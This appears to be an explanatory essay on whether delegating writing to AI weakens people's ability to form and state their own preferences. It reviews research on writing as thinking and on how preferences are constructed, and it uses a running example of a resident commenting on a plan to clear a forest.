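# Does delegating writing to AI weaken people's ability to form and state their own preferences?

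## What the worry claims, and what would count as evidence for it

Delegating writing means having an AI system write what a person would otherwise write, from the end of a sentence to a whole document. These systems are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. People use them to write emails, job applications, complaints, public comments and instructions for other AI systems.

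The worry starts from the idea that people work out what they want partly by putting it into words. If that is right, someone who lets an AI do the writing may end up less sure of what they want and less able to say it. They would then have trouble telling an AI system what to do, or noticing that it did something else.

### Who holds the worry, and who doubts it

In *Writes and Write-Nots* (2024), the essayist and investor Paul Graham predicted that in a couple of decades few people will be able to write. He does not object to all skills dying out (he mentions blacksmiths), but he objects to losing writing because he thinks some thinking can only be done by writing. He therefore expects a world of "writes and write-nots" to also be one of "thinks and think-nots". He offers no data for the forecast, and it concerns thinking in general. The blog essay *Outsourcing thinking* (2026) addresses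 preferences more closely. It counts the work of finding clear language for an opinion as part of participating in public debate, and asks: "Am I really participating if I'm not finding my own words?"

That essay replies to Andy Masley's *The lump of cognition fallacy*, which argues against the assumption that there is a fixed amount of thinking to do, so that whatever a chatbot does leaves less for its user. Masley points out that someone who watches a film has let other people do the imagining, and may come away with more to think about. Similarly, the philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that include resources from outside the body.

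Masley still lists cases where handing over thinking is bad, such as work that builds tacit knowledge a person will need later. *Outsourcing thinking* largely accepts the list but disagrees about how much of ordinary life it covers. Neither settles whether working out what one wants, sentence by sentence, belongs on the list. A commenter on Masley's essay thought it does: "It's by refining what we write that we develop our opinions."

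### Preferences, values and opinions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to a person or group, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas a word like "good" rates one thing alone. People can rank outcomes, options, or the things a piece of work might achieve.

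*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, describes someone deciding whether to support a local project that would clear a forest. In one version, this person is short of time and asks an AI to draft a public comment. This example, slightly adapted, can illustrate most of the distinctions. A town council invites comments on a plan to clear a forest for housing. A resident sees three possible results: the council clears the whole forest, clears only the strip beside the road, or clears nothing.

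Her values are broader than anything on that list. Sharma and colleagues define values as "deeper guiding principles that transcend particular situations", and hers might include care for old woodland and a belief that towns owe young families somewhere to live. Both are relevant to the plan, but they do not determine her ranking. An opinion is a view on some question and need not rank anything. For instance, she may think that the council ran the consultation badly. So an experiment that records a change of opinion on a public question does not establish what the person would choose.

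### Forming a preference and stating it

Forming a preference means settling on a ranking. Suppose the resident is sure that she likes full clearance least but has not decided between clearing the strip and clearing nothing. Philosophers call such a ranking incomplete, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness. There may be exactly one answer, which she would reach by reflecting or learning more. There may be several rankings she could equally well reach. Or she may be unable to compare the value of homes with that of old trees at all.

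If her ranking already exists, writing could help her find it. If several rankings are still possible, the considerations she happens to write down first could determine which one she ends up with, and an AI's suggestion could do so just as easily.

An incomplete ranking is not a defect in itself. A person who knows which of five objects she likes best does not need to rank the other four. The gap in the resident's ranking matters because the council may well choose between the two options she has not compared.

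Stating a preference means putting it into words that other people, or a machine, can act on correctly. The most exact way to do this is to write a specification, which is a list of separate requirements for the result, each of which someone can check. If the resident settles on the strip, a specification for her comment might require that it oppose full clearance, accept the strip only if the footpath stays, mention the flooding lower down the hill, and accuse nobody.

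She may know what she wants but word it badly, or she may send a fluent comment in favour of a ranking she never formed. These two problems are hard to tell apart while writing. In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, the science writer Tim Requarth says that a writer who is stuck may be tired, lack the right words, or not know what they are trying to say, and that all three feel the same at the time. Someone who turns to an AI because the words won't come may therefore be handing over a decision they have not yet made.

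### Degrees of delegation

Delegating writing is a case of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task demands. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives the everyday examples of tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner, in *Offloading?*, objects to stretching the term to cover AI. He argues that a person who writes the intermediate steps of a sum on paper is still thinking, whereas an AI that drafts an email does the composing and organising itself, which he calls outsourcing. The wider usage has stuck, but his distinction is useful here. If the resident sets a phone reminder of the council's deadline, she still has to decide what she wants to ask for, but a finished draft can save her from deciding.

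How much it saves her depends on what she delegates. With sentence completion, she writes the comment and the software suggests the next few words. She types "I ask the council to" and sees "reject this proposal". If she has already decided she wants the strip but accepts the words in haste, she has misstated her preference. If she hasn't decided, the suggestion appears just when she would have had to choose a verb, and so choose between the strip and nothing.

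When AI edits a text she has already written in full, the main danger is that it changes the preference she stated. "I could live with losing the strip" may come back as "I support development along the road", which is smoother but means something different. *Outsourcing thinking* argues that the meaning of a text usually can't be separated from its expression, and warns that the line between helping with grammar and in effect writing for the user is very thin. There is less risk to how she forms her preferences, since she has already worked out her position once, but she loses the second pass in which she might have noticed that two of her paragraphs contradict each other.

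When the AI drafts from her notes, she provides the points and the AI connects and weighs them. Her notes read "flooding, footpath, need for homes, old oaks". To turn them into prose herself, she would have to use words like "although" or "because" and say which considerations outweigh others. The AI may give the four points equal space when one matters far more to her than the rest, and she may never have to work out that it does.

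A one-line request, such as "write a comment against clearing the forest", leaves nearly everything to the AI. It picks the reasons, perhaps wildlife and carbon, when she had flooding in mind. It will probably oppose any clearance, because the request did not mention the strip. The comment then misstates her position, and because it is already finished, she can skip the comparison she had not yet made. In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, a working paper on scholarly writing, Fourie (2026) describes such a draft as a default: an author who makes no effort now gets a plausible text instead of none, and has to decide whether to reject it. Fourie treats this mechanism as a prediction that nobody has yet tested on scholars.

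Finally, she may let the AI propose the goals. She describes the plan and asks what she should want from the council. The AI suggests a delay, an environmental survey and new planting elsewhere, and she picks the survey. Her comment may then state her preference perfectly, since her preference is now whatever she picked. A researcher who compared the comment with her stated position would find no error, and any harm would lie entirely in how she formed her preference. There might also be no harm, because the AI could have mentioned an option she hadn't known about and would have chosen after long thought.

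These degrees measure how much of the work the AI does, which is only a rough guide to how much it displaces the forming of preferences. Fourie distinguishes the share of sentences that an author delegates from the share of "first putting the problem into words". Someone who roughly drafts her own position and then has an AI translate all of it delegates nearly all the sentences but almost none of the framing. Accepting a single AI suggestion that changes an important verb can displace more of the framing than the whole translation does.

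### Four claims

The worry contains four claims, and each could be false while the ones before it are true:

1. Writing helps people form preferences.
2. Delegating the writing removes that help.
3. The loss lasts when the AI is gone.
4. The loss makes people worse at directing and checking AI.

To test whether writing helps people form preferences, a researcher would compare people who write about a choice with people who spend as long thinking or talking about it. The researcher would then measure how settled their rankings are by checking whether they stay the same a week later and when the question is reworded. Evidence that writing helps students remember science lessons is encouraging, but it concerns memory rather than preferences.

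Even if writing helps people form preferences, delegating it to AI might not remove that benefit. Requarth sets out the argument for this without fully accepting it. The benefit may come from putting a vague idea into any external form that someone can inspect, in which case talking with a colleague or an AI might work as well as an hour of writing alone. Testing this requires randomly assigning people to write with or without AI, then asking them what they want instead of inferring it from their texts. Comparing the texts alone mostly shows whether the AI's wording conveys what the writer meant, which concerns stating preferences rather than forming them.

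Whether a loss would last depends partly on the kind of capacity involved. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish skills, which people learn and maintain through practice, from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory. They expect skills to suffer when people hand the relevant work entirely to AI, and think basic abilities may be more resilient, since even deliberate training hardly changes them. Stating a preference looks like a skill, but forming one is harder to classify. If people learn to weigh considerations against each other by writing, they could get out of practice, but if forming a preference is closer to a basic ability, it should hold up much better.

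The claim about directing and checking AI is about oversight, which means telling an AI system what to do, judging whether it did it, and correcting it. A person can lose a skill and still be able to do all of this. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters to them, or acting on it. Losing the ability to write an elegant paragraph would not meet that standard, but losing the habit of asking "would I accept the strip?" might, because a resident who never asks it cannot put the answer in her instructions or notice that the draft leaves it out.

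### A bad outcome and a lost ability

Suppose the council receives a comment asking it to clear nothing, from a resident who would have accepted the strip. That outcome is bad, but she may be as able as before to write her own comment next year. Sharma and colleagues define the harm they study by "outcomes, not capacities", and cite the public comment to show that the harm can occur while the capacity stays intact. An AI could also write her an excellent comment every year for ten years while her own ability declined, and the decline would not be visible in the comments.

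Fourie puts the same distinction into a simple model, in which writing yields a text now and also changes the judgment that the author will have later:

judgment next period = (1 − δ) × judgment now + L(g, r, v, f)

In Fourie's model, a scholar's judgment fades at the rate δ and practice replenishes it by an amount L. L depends on the scholar's own work of turning a vague idea into words (g), on revision (r), on checking against sources (v) and on feedback from others (f). Delegating the first framing of a problem to AI lowers g, but an AI that criticises the scholar's own attempt may raise r and f, so using AI can raise or lower L overall. Fourie acknowledges that these four inputs are a modelling choice. The part that carries over to preferences is that the equation does not include the quality of today's text.

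Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice once a tool does the work. It shows up only in an unaided test, taken after the AI is removed. While the AI is available, a score measures the person and the AI together, so a good score doesn't show whether the person's own ability has improved, declined or stayed the same. Researchers do not always test people without the AI. In *The Wrong Test*, Cardoso-Silva (2026) examines a review that pooled experiments on ChatGPT and found higher academic performance among students who used it. Of the 51 studies behind that finding, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they could, and only nine clearly prohibited it.

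An unaided test also needs a baseline. Cash and colleagues cite a study of doctors who look for adenomas, a type of growth, during endoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients in the three months before an AI detection tool arrived, and in 22.4% of the cases they examined without it in the three months after. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so some other change in those months could explain the drop.

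The timing of a test also matters, because a poor result five minutes after people stop using an AI could reflect boredom. Fourie reports four experiments, with 3,562 participants in all, in which people who had worked with an AI were more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone. A test some weeks later would be better evidence of a lost ability.

Testing people without AI can miss their ability to direct and check it. Cardoso-Silva retells a study in which schoolchildren and college students had to plan how to save bald eagles. Both groups produced inadequate plans. But when the researchers asked what they would need to find out, the children wanted to know how big eagles are, while the students asked about ecosystems and which specialists to consult. Similarly, a resident who can no longer write a good comment alone might still know what to ask an AI about the forest.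 Measuring that ability requires a separate test in which she can use the AI.

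## Research on writing as a way of thinking

People who say that writing is thinking can draw on more than forty years of research into how writers work. Three accounts from that research explain how writing could change what a writer thinks. They differ on which part of writing causes the change, and so on what a person gives up by letting an AI produce the sentences.

### Planning, translating and reviewing

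Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, traces the idea that writing is a way of thinking partly to a theory that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981. They divided writing into planning (finding things to say, organising them and setting goals), translating (turning ideas into sentences) and reviewing (rereading and changing the text). Writers move back and forth between these processes. They plan in the middle of a sentence and revise sentences they haven't yet written down.

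According to Flower and Hayes, writers make discoveries by working out how to get a point across to a reader. Suppose the resident commenting on the forest plan writes that clearing the trees will cause flooding. She imagines a councillor asking which trees, and realizes she has no answer for the strip beside the road. She goes back to planning, and may change her view of the strip. Flower and Hayes thought that experienced writers weigh alternatives even when choosing words, while children tend to write whatever comes to mind.

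They also thought that the three processes compete for limited attention. The psychologist Ronald Kellogg repeatedly found that people wrote better texts when they outlined first, apparently because they could sort out their ideas before they worked on the wording. An AI that writes the sentences might free attention in the same way.

In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (2012), Hayes stopped treating planning and reviewing as basic writing processes. In his newer model, a writer proposes ideas, puts them into language, transcribes them and evaluates the result. Making a written plan involves all four processes, so someone who writes notes for an AI therefore still puts some of her ideas into language.

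### Telling what one knows and transforming it

Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia wanted to explain how beginners write acceptable texts with so little of this problem-solving. *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition* (Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia, 1988) describes two ways of writing. In knowledge telling, the writer uses the topic and the type of text as cues to search memory, checks that what comes up is suitable, and writes it down. If the resident writes this way, she remembers the usual reasons for opposing a housing plan and lists them. Her comment may be sensible, but it contains only what she already knew.

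In knowledge transforming, the writer goes back and forth between working out what she believes and working out what will persuade the reader. To strengthen her case, the resident looks for an example of flooding. She recalls that the worst flood came from a blocked drain, so she gives up the belief that the strip holds back water and needs another argument. Experts can write in either way, while beginners mostly use knowledge telling.

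Bereiter and colleagues looked for the two ways of writing by asking 36 schoolchildren and six adults to plan an essay on whether children should choose their school subjects. The participants thought aloud and could make notes. Raters then scored each plan's main point, giving the lowest score to a bare yes or no and the highest to a separate idea, such as that choice should increase with age. People with the lowest score took a median of about 15 seconds to reach their main point, while everyone else took a median of more than six minutes. For 34 of the 42 participants, the main point of the finished essay got the same score as that of the plan.

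This suggests that people can do much of the transforming before they write any of the text. But the researchers had told everyone to plan as much as possible, and prompted them to plan more when they were ready to write. And because the scores measured how developed a main point was, a writer who switched from yes to no halfway through the essay could keep the same score.

In a second experiment, which is relevant to reviewing, students in Grades 5 and 11 (aged about 10 and 16) wrote about a job that people don't appreciate enough. The researchers then showed them statements of their essay's main point, some of which were written to mislead by presenting a side issue as the main point. For an essay about school caretakers, the misleading statement was mostly about vandals. Of the eight younger students who saw only a misleading statement, seven thought it made their point more clearly than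 their own essay had. The older students were much better at telling good statements from bad ones. Bereiter and colleagues concluded that the younger students had probably never aimed at a main point, so they had nothing to compare the statements with. However, the groups were tiny, and students six years apart in school differ in many ways besides how they plan.

### Finding out by writing sentences

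In both of these accounts, the writer retrieves ideas from memory and then puts them into words. The psychologist David Galbraith thinks these accounts don't explain how people come up with much of what they write. Galbraith and Baaijen (2018) argue in *The Work of Writing* that much of a person's knowledge of a topic is a pattern of connections in memory, built up by everything she has learned, and contains no ready-made statements. She finds out what this knowledge implies by producing sentences from it.

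When a writer thinks about a topic, the network of connections settles on a message, but one sentence can express only part of it. Writing that sentence damps down the part she has expressed, so the next sentence draws more on what is left. A qualification, or even a contradiction, may therefore appear several sentences later.

Galbraith and Baaijen give an invented example of a student explaining why a balance beam tips. She writes that the heavier side goes down, then adds that this holds if the weights are in the same place. She realises that a weight nearer the centre might not tip the beam, and ends by wondering whether weight and distance both matter, an idea she did not have in mind when she started.

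In the other, reflective process, the writer judges ideas she has already put into words and arranges them for a reader. This is close to knowledge transforming, but Galbraith and Baaijen think it improves the organisation of what she knows without adding new content. They also think the two processes interfere with each other. Following a thought wherever it leads produces a messy text, and sticking to a plan can stop the thought before it is developed.

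One participant in their research had to discuss whether dependence on computers and the internet was a good development. She gradually reached a conclusion over several paragraphs, helped by a slogan about drinking in moderation. She then made "enjoy the internet but in moderation" her title and deleted the paragraphs that had led to it. If an AI had written the finished article for her, she would never have written those paragraphs.

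### What a person would lose to an AI

All three accounts describe people who write their own sentences, so what they predict about AI is a matter of inference.

Suppose the resident plans her comment and an AI writes it. On Flower and Hayes's account, she keeps control of the goals and organisation and can give them more attention, but she misses the chance to rethink her plan when a sentence doesn't work. On Bereiter and Scardamalia's account, she loses little, as long as she moves back and forth between what she believes and what will persuade while planning. A person who would only have listed familiar reasons loses even less. Galbraith's account implies the greatest loss, because it treats producing sentences as the source of new ideas. The resident could still rearrange the thoughts she knows she has, but she might never discover the doubt about the strip that would have come up in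 her fourth sentence.

Both accounts imply that a writer loses more if she only reviews a draft that the AI also planned than if she plans it herself. In Flower and Hayes's model, reviewing can lead to new planning, but she would first have to notice that the draft's goals are not hers. On Bereiter and Scardamalia's account, she has not searched for a main point, so she could accept a side issue as her main point, as the younger students did.

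Galbraith's account allows that reading might help somewhat, since a sentence can provoke a reaction. Galbraith and Baaijen cite a 2004 study by Perry Klein in which university students wrote explanations of simple science demonstrations. Of the students whose explanations improved, a substantial minority had written a first explanation and immediately rejected it. A poor explanation from an AI might have the same effect, but these students were reacting to their own sentences.

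### A test with keystrokes

Baaijen and Galbraith (2018), in *Discovery Through Writing*, tested Galbraith's account against the two older ones, which they group together as problem-solving accounts. They recruited 84 students at the University of Groningen who had scored either high or low on self-monitoring, the tendency to adapt your behaviour to the people around you. They analysed data from 78 of them.

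Every student spent ten minutes listing ideas about whether growing dependence on computers and the internet is a good development. The researchers then randomly assigned each student to one of two five-minute planning tasks. One group wrote a single sentence summing up their opinion, and the other made a structured outline. Everyone then had 30 minutes to write a newspaper article arguing for their own view.

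The researchers calculated two measures from keystroke logs. The first was how much a student moved around and rearranged the text instead of writing it from start to finish. The second was how the student produced sentences. Controlled writers paused longer and then wrote cleanly, while spontaneous writers paused briefly and revised a lot as they went.

The researchers measured understanding with a single self-rating question. Before and after writing, students rated how much they felt they knew about the topic on a scale from 1 to 7. Two judges separately rated the quality of the articles.

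Students who rearranged their text more reported larger gains in understanding, as all the accounts would predict. But the problem-solving accounts also predict larger gains among students who wrote controlled sentences, while Galbraith's predicts them among students who wrote spontaneously. The results favour Galbraith's account. Among students with a one-sentence plan, the spontaneous writers reported the larger gains, though spontaneous writing also went with poorer articles. Among students with an outline, gains were generally small, and spontaneous writers tended to feel that they knew less than before.

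These results are still fairly weak evidence. The researchers assigned the plans at random, but whether students wrote spontaneously or carefully depended on their habits, so some other difference between the students could explain the gains. The sample was also so small that one apparently significant result disappeared when the researchers removed a single unusual student.

People may also feel that they know more without having more new ideas. Baaijen, Galbraith and De Glopper (2010), in *Writing*, reported earlier on what appear to be the same 84 students. Among those with a one-sentence plan, students whose rating of their own knowledge rose after writing listed about five new ideas, compared with about eight for students whose rating stayed the same. Galbraith and Baaijen accept that a problem-solving account could perhaps explain the evidence after the fact, and that nobody has yet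 shown that writing sentences draws on memory in the way Galbraith proposes.

If the results hold up, how much a person loses by having an AI write for them depends on how they would have written without it. The students with outlines gained little even though they wrote every sentence themselves, so they would have lost little if an AI had written from those outlines. The loss should be largest for someone who would have started with a rough opinion and worked out the rest while writing.

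Whether writing deepens understanding may also depend on what people think writing is for. Galbraith and Baaijen describe a related analysis from 2014, in which students who saw writing as a way to deepen their understanding understood their topic better only when they worked from a one-sentence plan. Students who saw writing as reporting what authorities say wrote better from an outline, but didn't understand the topic any better.

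### Writing in school lessons

Much more evidence exists on whether writing helps students learn school subjects, and it comes from tests instead of self-ratings. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Steve Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) pooled 56 experiments with students in Grades 1 to 12. On average, writing about the material raised test results by 0.30 standard deviations.

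A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If a class averages 60 points and about two thirds of its students score between 50 and 70, one standard deviation is ten points and the effect of writing is three points. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), a summary for teachers, describes the same effect by noting that more than 61% of the students who wrote did better than the average of the control group. If writing had no effect, that figure would be about 50%.

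The control groups covered the same content in the same amount of teaching time. In 41 of the experiments they did no writing of this kind, and in the other 15 they did less of it. Clearing House Unterricht describes one experiment in which 73 biology students all wrote a textbook-style article. Half then also wrote a newspaper article, while the others copied from the board or filled in worksheets. The students who wrote the second article did better on a test, and their lead had grown eight weeks later. Because the control group did ordinary classwork, the experiment doesn't show how writing compares with an equally long discussion.

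The average may also somewhat overstate the effect. According to Clearing House Unterricht, the effect was 0.21 in experiments that assigned students at random and 0.42 in those that did not. Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay found no statistically reliable link between a study's quality and its result, but random assignment gives better evidence of cause and effect. The Hechinger Report's *Evidence increases for writing during math class* reports that in 18% of the studies, students who wrote learned less than those who didn't. The researchers looked for a type of assignment that reduced learning but did not find one.

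### From understanding to preferences

None of this research measured whether people knew better what they wanted. A student whose answers on a science test get closer to the right ones has learned something, but the resident's choice between clearing the strip and clearing nothing has no right answer. Neither a test score nor a feeling of knowing more shows whether her ranking has become more settled. This research therefore provides support only by analogy for the claim that writing helps people form preferences.

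The analogy is reasonable up to a point. The Groningen students argued for their own opinions, and Bereiter and colleagues counted working out "what the writer actually believes" as part of searching for a main point. An undecided resident is also like someone who half understands a topic, because she knows several relevant things but has not yet put them together.

Galbraith's account fits preferences best if a writer already has an inclination that writing can bring out. Galbraith and Baaijen assume that the underlying connections in memory stay the same during a single writing session, whereas psychologists who study constructed preferences think that people often form a preference only when they have to choose.

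The analogy is weakest where people write to persuade. Trying to persuade can improve a writer's understanding by making her test her claims, but it also gives her a reason to choose whichever point will convince. The resident may lead with carbon because the council has a carbon target, even though she really cares about the old oaks. Baaijen and Galbraith cite a 2004 study in which people high in self-monitoring came up with different ideas for different audiences, while people low in it came up with the same ones. Writing a public comment may be a poor way for someone high in self-monitoring to find out what she wants. A private note might work better, and she could then let an AI write the public version without losing much.

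### Whether talking or sketching would do as well

Requarth sets out the argument that talking might work as well as writing, and Galbraith's account gives it some support. Galbraith and Baaijen call drawing out implicit knowledge "an intrinsic consequence of language production", which would include speech. They think writing has two further advantages: the writer can follow her own line of thought without a conversational partner, and the words stay on the page for her to inspect. Someone who dictates for ten minutes and reads the transcript has both advantages.

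In the study of essay planning by Bereiter and colleagues, participants worked out their main points while talking aloud, although they also had paper for notes. A 1996 experiment by Rau and Sebrechts, reviewed by Galbraith and Baaijen, compares speech with writing more directly. Some students thought aloud about an essay before writing it, and others thought aloud while making a written outline. Students who only talked spent 90% of their remarks on producing content, while those who outlined spent 70% on how to present it to a reader. The outliners wrote better essays, and this kind of planning accounted for the difference. So talking produced plenty of ideas, and the written outline helped students organise them. However, the experiment measured the quality of the essays, not what the students understood or wanted.

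In another study from the same review, Arnold and colleagues (2017) had 100 undergraduates study texts about astronomy. Two days later, students who had written an essay or written down all they could remember understood the texts better than students who had highlighted passages or made notes. This held only for students who were relatively good at forming an organised picture of what they read, and writing from memory helped only when the result read like an essay. Writing connected prose therefore seems to help understanding more than writing a list.

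But this may vary between people. In a 1992 study by Galbraith, people low in self-monitoring had few new ideas after making notes and many after writing a full text, whereas people high in self-monitoring had more after making notes.

The evidence on sketching is more indirect. In two experiments by Galbraith and colleagues, outlining stopped improving the final texts when students had to do a task that loaded their spatial memory while they outlined. This suggests that people organise ideas partly by arranging them in space, and a diagram might help with that as much as an outline does.

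Galbraith and Baaijen compare the reflective process they describe to reasoning as Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber understand it. Mercier and Sperber hold that people reason mainly to produce and judge arguments in conversation. If they are right, talking with a neighbour who disagrees could help the resident more than an hour of writing alone.

People also write when they tell an AI what to do. If the resident explains the plan and her doubts about it to a chatbot in five paragraphs, she has written the kind of sentences that Galbraith thinks bring out new ideas, even if the AI then writes every word of the comment.

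## Psychological experiments on how preferences are formed and put into words

The idea that people often construct a preference only when they have to choose comes partly from experiments in which participants' stated preferences depended on how they were asked. The best-known ones use bets.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, and the other was a long shot with a bigger prize. In one pair, a roulette wheel with 36 numbers decided the result:

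- Safe bet: 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and 1 in 36 of losing 100.
- Long shot: 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, and 25 in 36 of losing 150.

A bet's average value is the sum of each result multiplied by its probability. The safe bet is worth (35/36 × 400) − (1/36 × 100), or about 386 points. The long shot is worth (11/36 × 1,600) − (25/36 × 150), or about 385.

One student saw this pair of bets three times and chose the safe bet every time. Lichtenstein and Slovic also asked him three times for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet. He always priced the safe bet at 400 points, but he priced the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. So he preferred to play the safe bet but put a higher value on the long shot. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes.

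Someone with these preferences can lose points without playing either bet. Suppose the experimenter owns both bets. The student buys the long shot for 550 points, the value he gave it. He swaps it for the safe bet, which he likes better, and then sells the safe bet back for 400. The experimenter owns both bets again, and the student has lost 150 points. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had contradicted themselves this way while playing for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how they could lose points. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

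In a larger experiment, 173 students chose between imaginary bets and picked the safe bet about half the time. Of these students, 127 later put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The students rated their preferences as fairly strong even when they later contradicted them, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

Careless answers can't explain the results either. Suppose each student has one true ranking, which puts the safe bet first with probability p, and sometimes misreports it when choosing or pricing. To fit the results of the larger experiment, p × (1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. At that value, careless students would also contradict themselves equally often in both directions, but the students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite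 in 3.1%.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards for the odds, but not far enough. When people choose, they can compare the two bets feature by feature, so the prize matters less. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, students tended to put a higher price on the long shot when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, but they were no more likely to choose it. One student said his valuation of a bet changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

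### Constructed preferences

From this and later research, Slovic concludes in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct their preferences while answering a question about them. He thinks this happens especially when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments or changes to the environment.

Economists tried hard to get rid of the reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the experiments, including that psychologists had run them, and designed their own experiments to rule these out, but the reversals remained. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found them among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, 87% of the people who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals,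 but they had to use markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

An experiment by Slovic, Irwin and colleagues is closer to the resident's choice about the forest. People chose between better air quality and a better computer, and also said how much each improvement was worth to them in cash. About 41% chose the air but put a higher price on the computer. The researchers had predicted this because choosing makes people look for reasons, and the reasons for wanting clean air seem nobler. Pricing favours the computer, since people know roughly what computers cost.

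Writing a public comment also draws out a preference, and it too requires reasons. The resident may find it easier to write about protecting old trees, which sounds nobler, than about wanting her daughter to be able to afford a flat nearby. She might therefore oppose all clearance in her comment, but accept clearing the strip if the council asked how much extra tax she would pay to save it. It isn't obvious which answer would reflect her real preference.

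In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue that constructing a preference is not irrational in itself, that people have to do it at least some of the time, and that what matters is whether they do it reasonably. They also point out that the usual tests of consistency assume the way a choice is presented contains no relevant information, an assumption that may be wrong when people face unfamiliar options.

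### Discovering preferences through practice

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Plott proposed a different explanation for inconsistent choices: people have stable preferences but need to discover them. Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that, on this view, people facing an unfamiliar task may be swayed by all sorts of biases, but with enough practice and good enough incentives, they make choices that reflect what they wanted all along.

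The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott used psychology only to explain mistakes, as if stable choices needed no explanation. He drew a comparison with vision, where people use blur as a sign of distance. This habit makes them overestimate distances in fog, but it also helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day.

The experimental evidence for Plott's hypothesis is mixed. Sugden and his colleagues found that people often kept violating the standard theory of rational choice after repeated practice with real incentives. But Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, cite several experiments in which people's choices became more rational with experience.

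Even if people do have preferences to discover, they may stop looking too early. In an online experiment by Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (*Preference Discovery*, 2019), 646 people spent a small budget on bread and fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit was worth a fixed number of points, but participants started with only a rough guess of that number and had to buy the fruit to learn it. They changed their minds mostly in the early rounds, then settled into their choices without having tried everything. They also became too pessimistic about the fruits they hadn't tried, because they were likely to buy a fruit they had overrated and learn its value, but had little reason to buy one they had underrated.

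Delaney and colleagues assigned the values in their experiment, so it can't show that people have hidden preferences in ordinary life, but it does show that consistent choices don't prove self-knowledge. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025), they argue more generally that choices will eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at a person's true preferences. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it*, note that companies, digital platforms and policymakers often design the experiences from which consumers learn what they like.

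Practice is more useful for some kinds of writing than for others. Someone who asks an AI for a weekly report can see what she dislikes about each report and change her instructions. A resident writing about her council's plan to clear a forest gets no such practice, because the council will clear it only once.

### Hard choices and easy choices

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a position between Slovic's and Plott's. They think people construct preferences when they are new to something and develop more stable ones with experience. They wanted to know which part of the experience makes preferences more stable.

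In their first experiment, 84 students earned money by listening to annoying noises, which differed in loudness, length and pay. Each student first completed 20 rounds in one of four groups. The first group only read descriptions of noises, and the second also heard the noises. The third group made easy choices, in which one option was the same noise for less pay. The fourth group made hard choices, such as whether higher pay was worth a louder noise.

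All the students then made 45 choices between new noises and finally rated them. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a contradiction each time a student had chosen a noise that she later rated lower than the alternative. They conclude that hard choices made preferences more stable, but the evidence is weak, since the total number of contradictions did not differ reliably between the groups they compared. They rely partly on the finding that contradictions became significantly rarer over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had started with hard choices. This might mean that this group had already done its learning.

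Hoeffler and Ariely found a clearer difference in confidence. Students who had started with easy choices felt surer of their later choices than those who had started with hard ones. The researchers suggest that the easy choices gave students a false sense of knowing what they wanted.

In the second experiment, 182 students saw pairs of products such as bicycles and microwaves. Half chose between the products and half only read about them. Afterward, those who had chosen gave somewhat narrower ranges for how important each feature was, but the difference was only marginally significant. The students were judging importance for the average student, so their answers were not strictly about their own preferences.

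The third experiment did ask about the students' own preferences. Thirty-nine students made 12 choices among microwaves and then rated them all. The share of choices that contradicted their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. But every student made choices, so the improvement may have come from seeing more microwaves rather than from choosing among them.

None of these students wrote about their choices. If Hoeffler and Ariely are right, facing a trade-off helps people form a preference, and writing helps only when it makes them face one. The resident could choose between the strip and nothing without writing, and an AI that asked her to choose would leave the trade-off to her. An AI that turns her four notes into a finished comment may make the trade-off for her. If it offers her two drafts and one is plainly bad, the easy choice may make her surer of her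 position than she should be.

### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

Some experiments suggest that putting a preference into words can make it worse or less clear, which is the opposite of what people who worry about delegating writing to AI assume.

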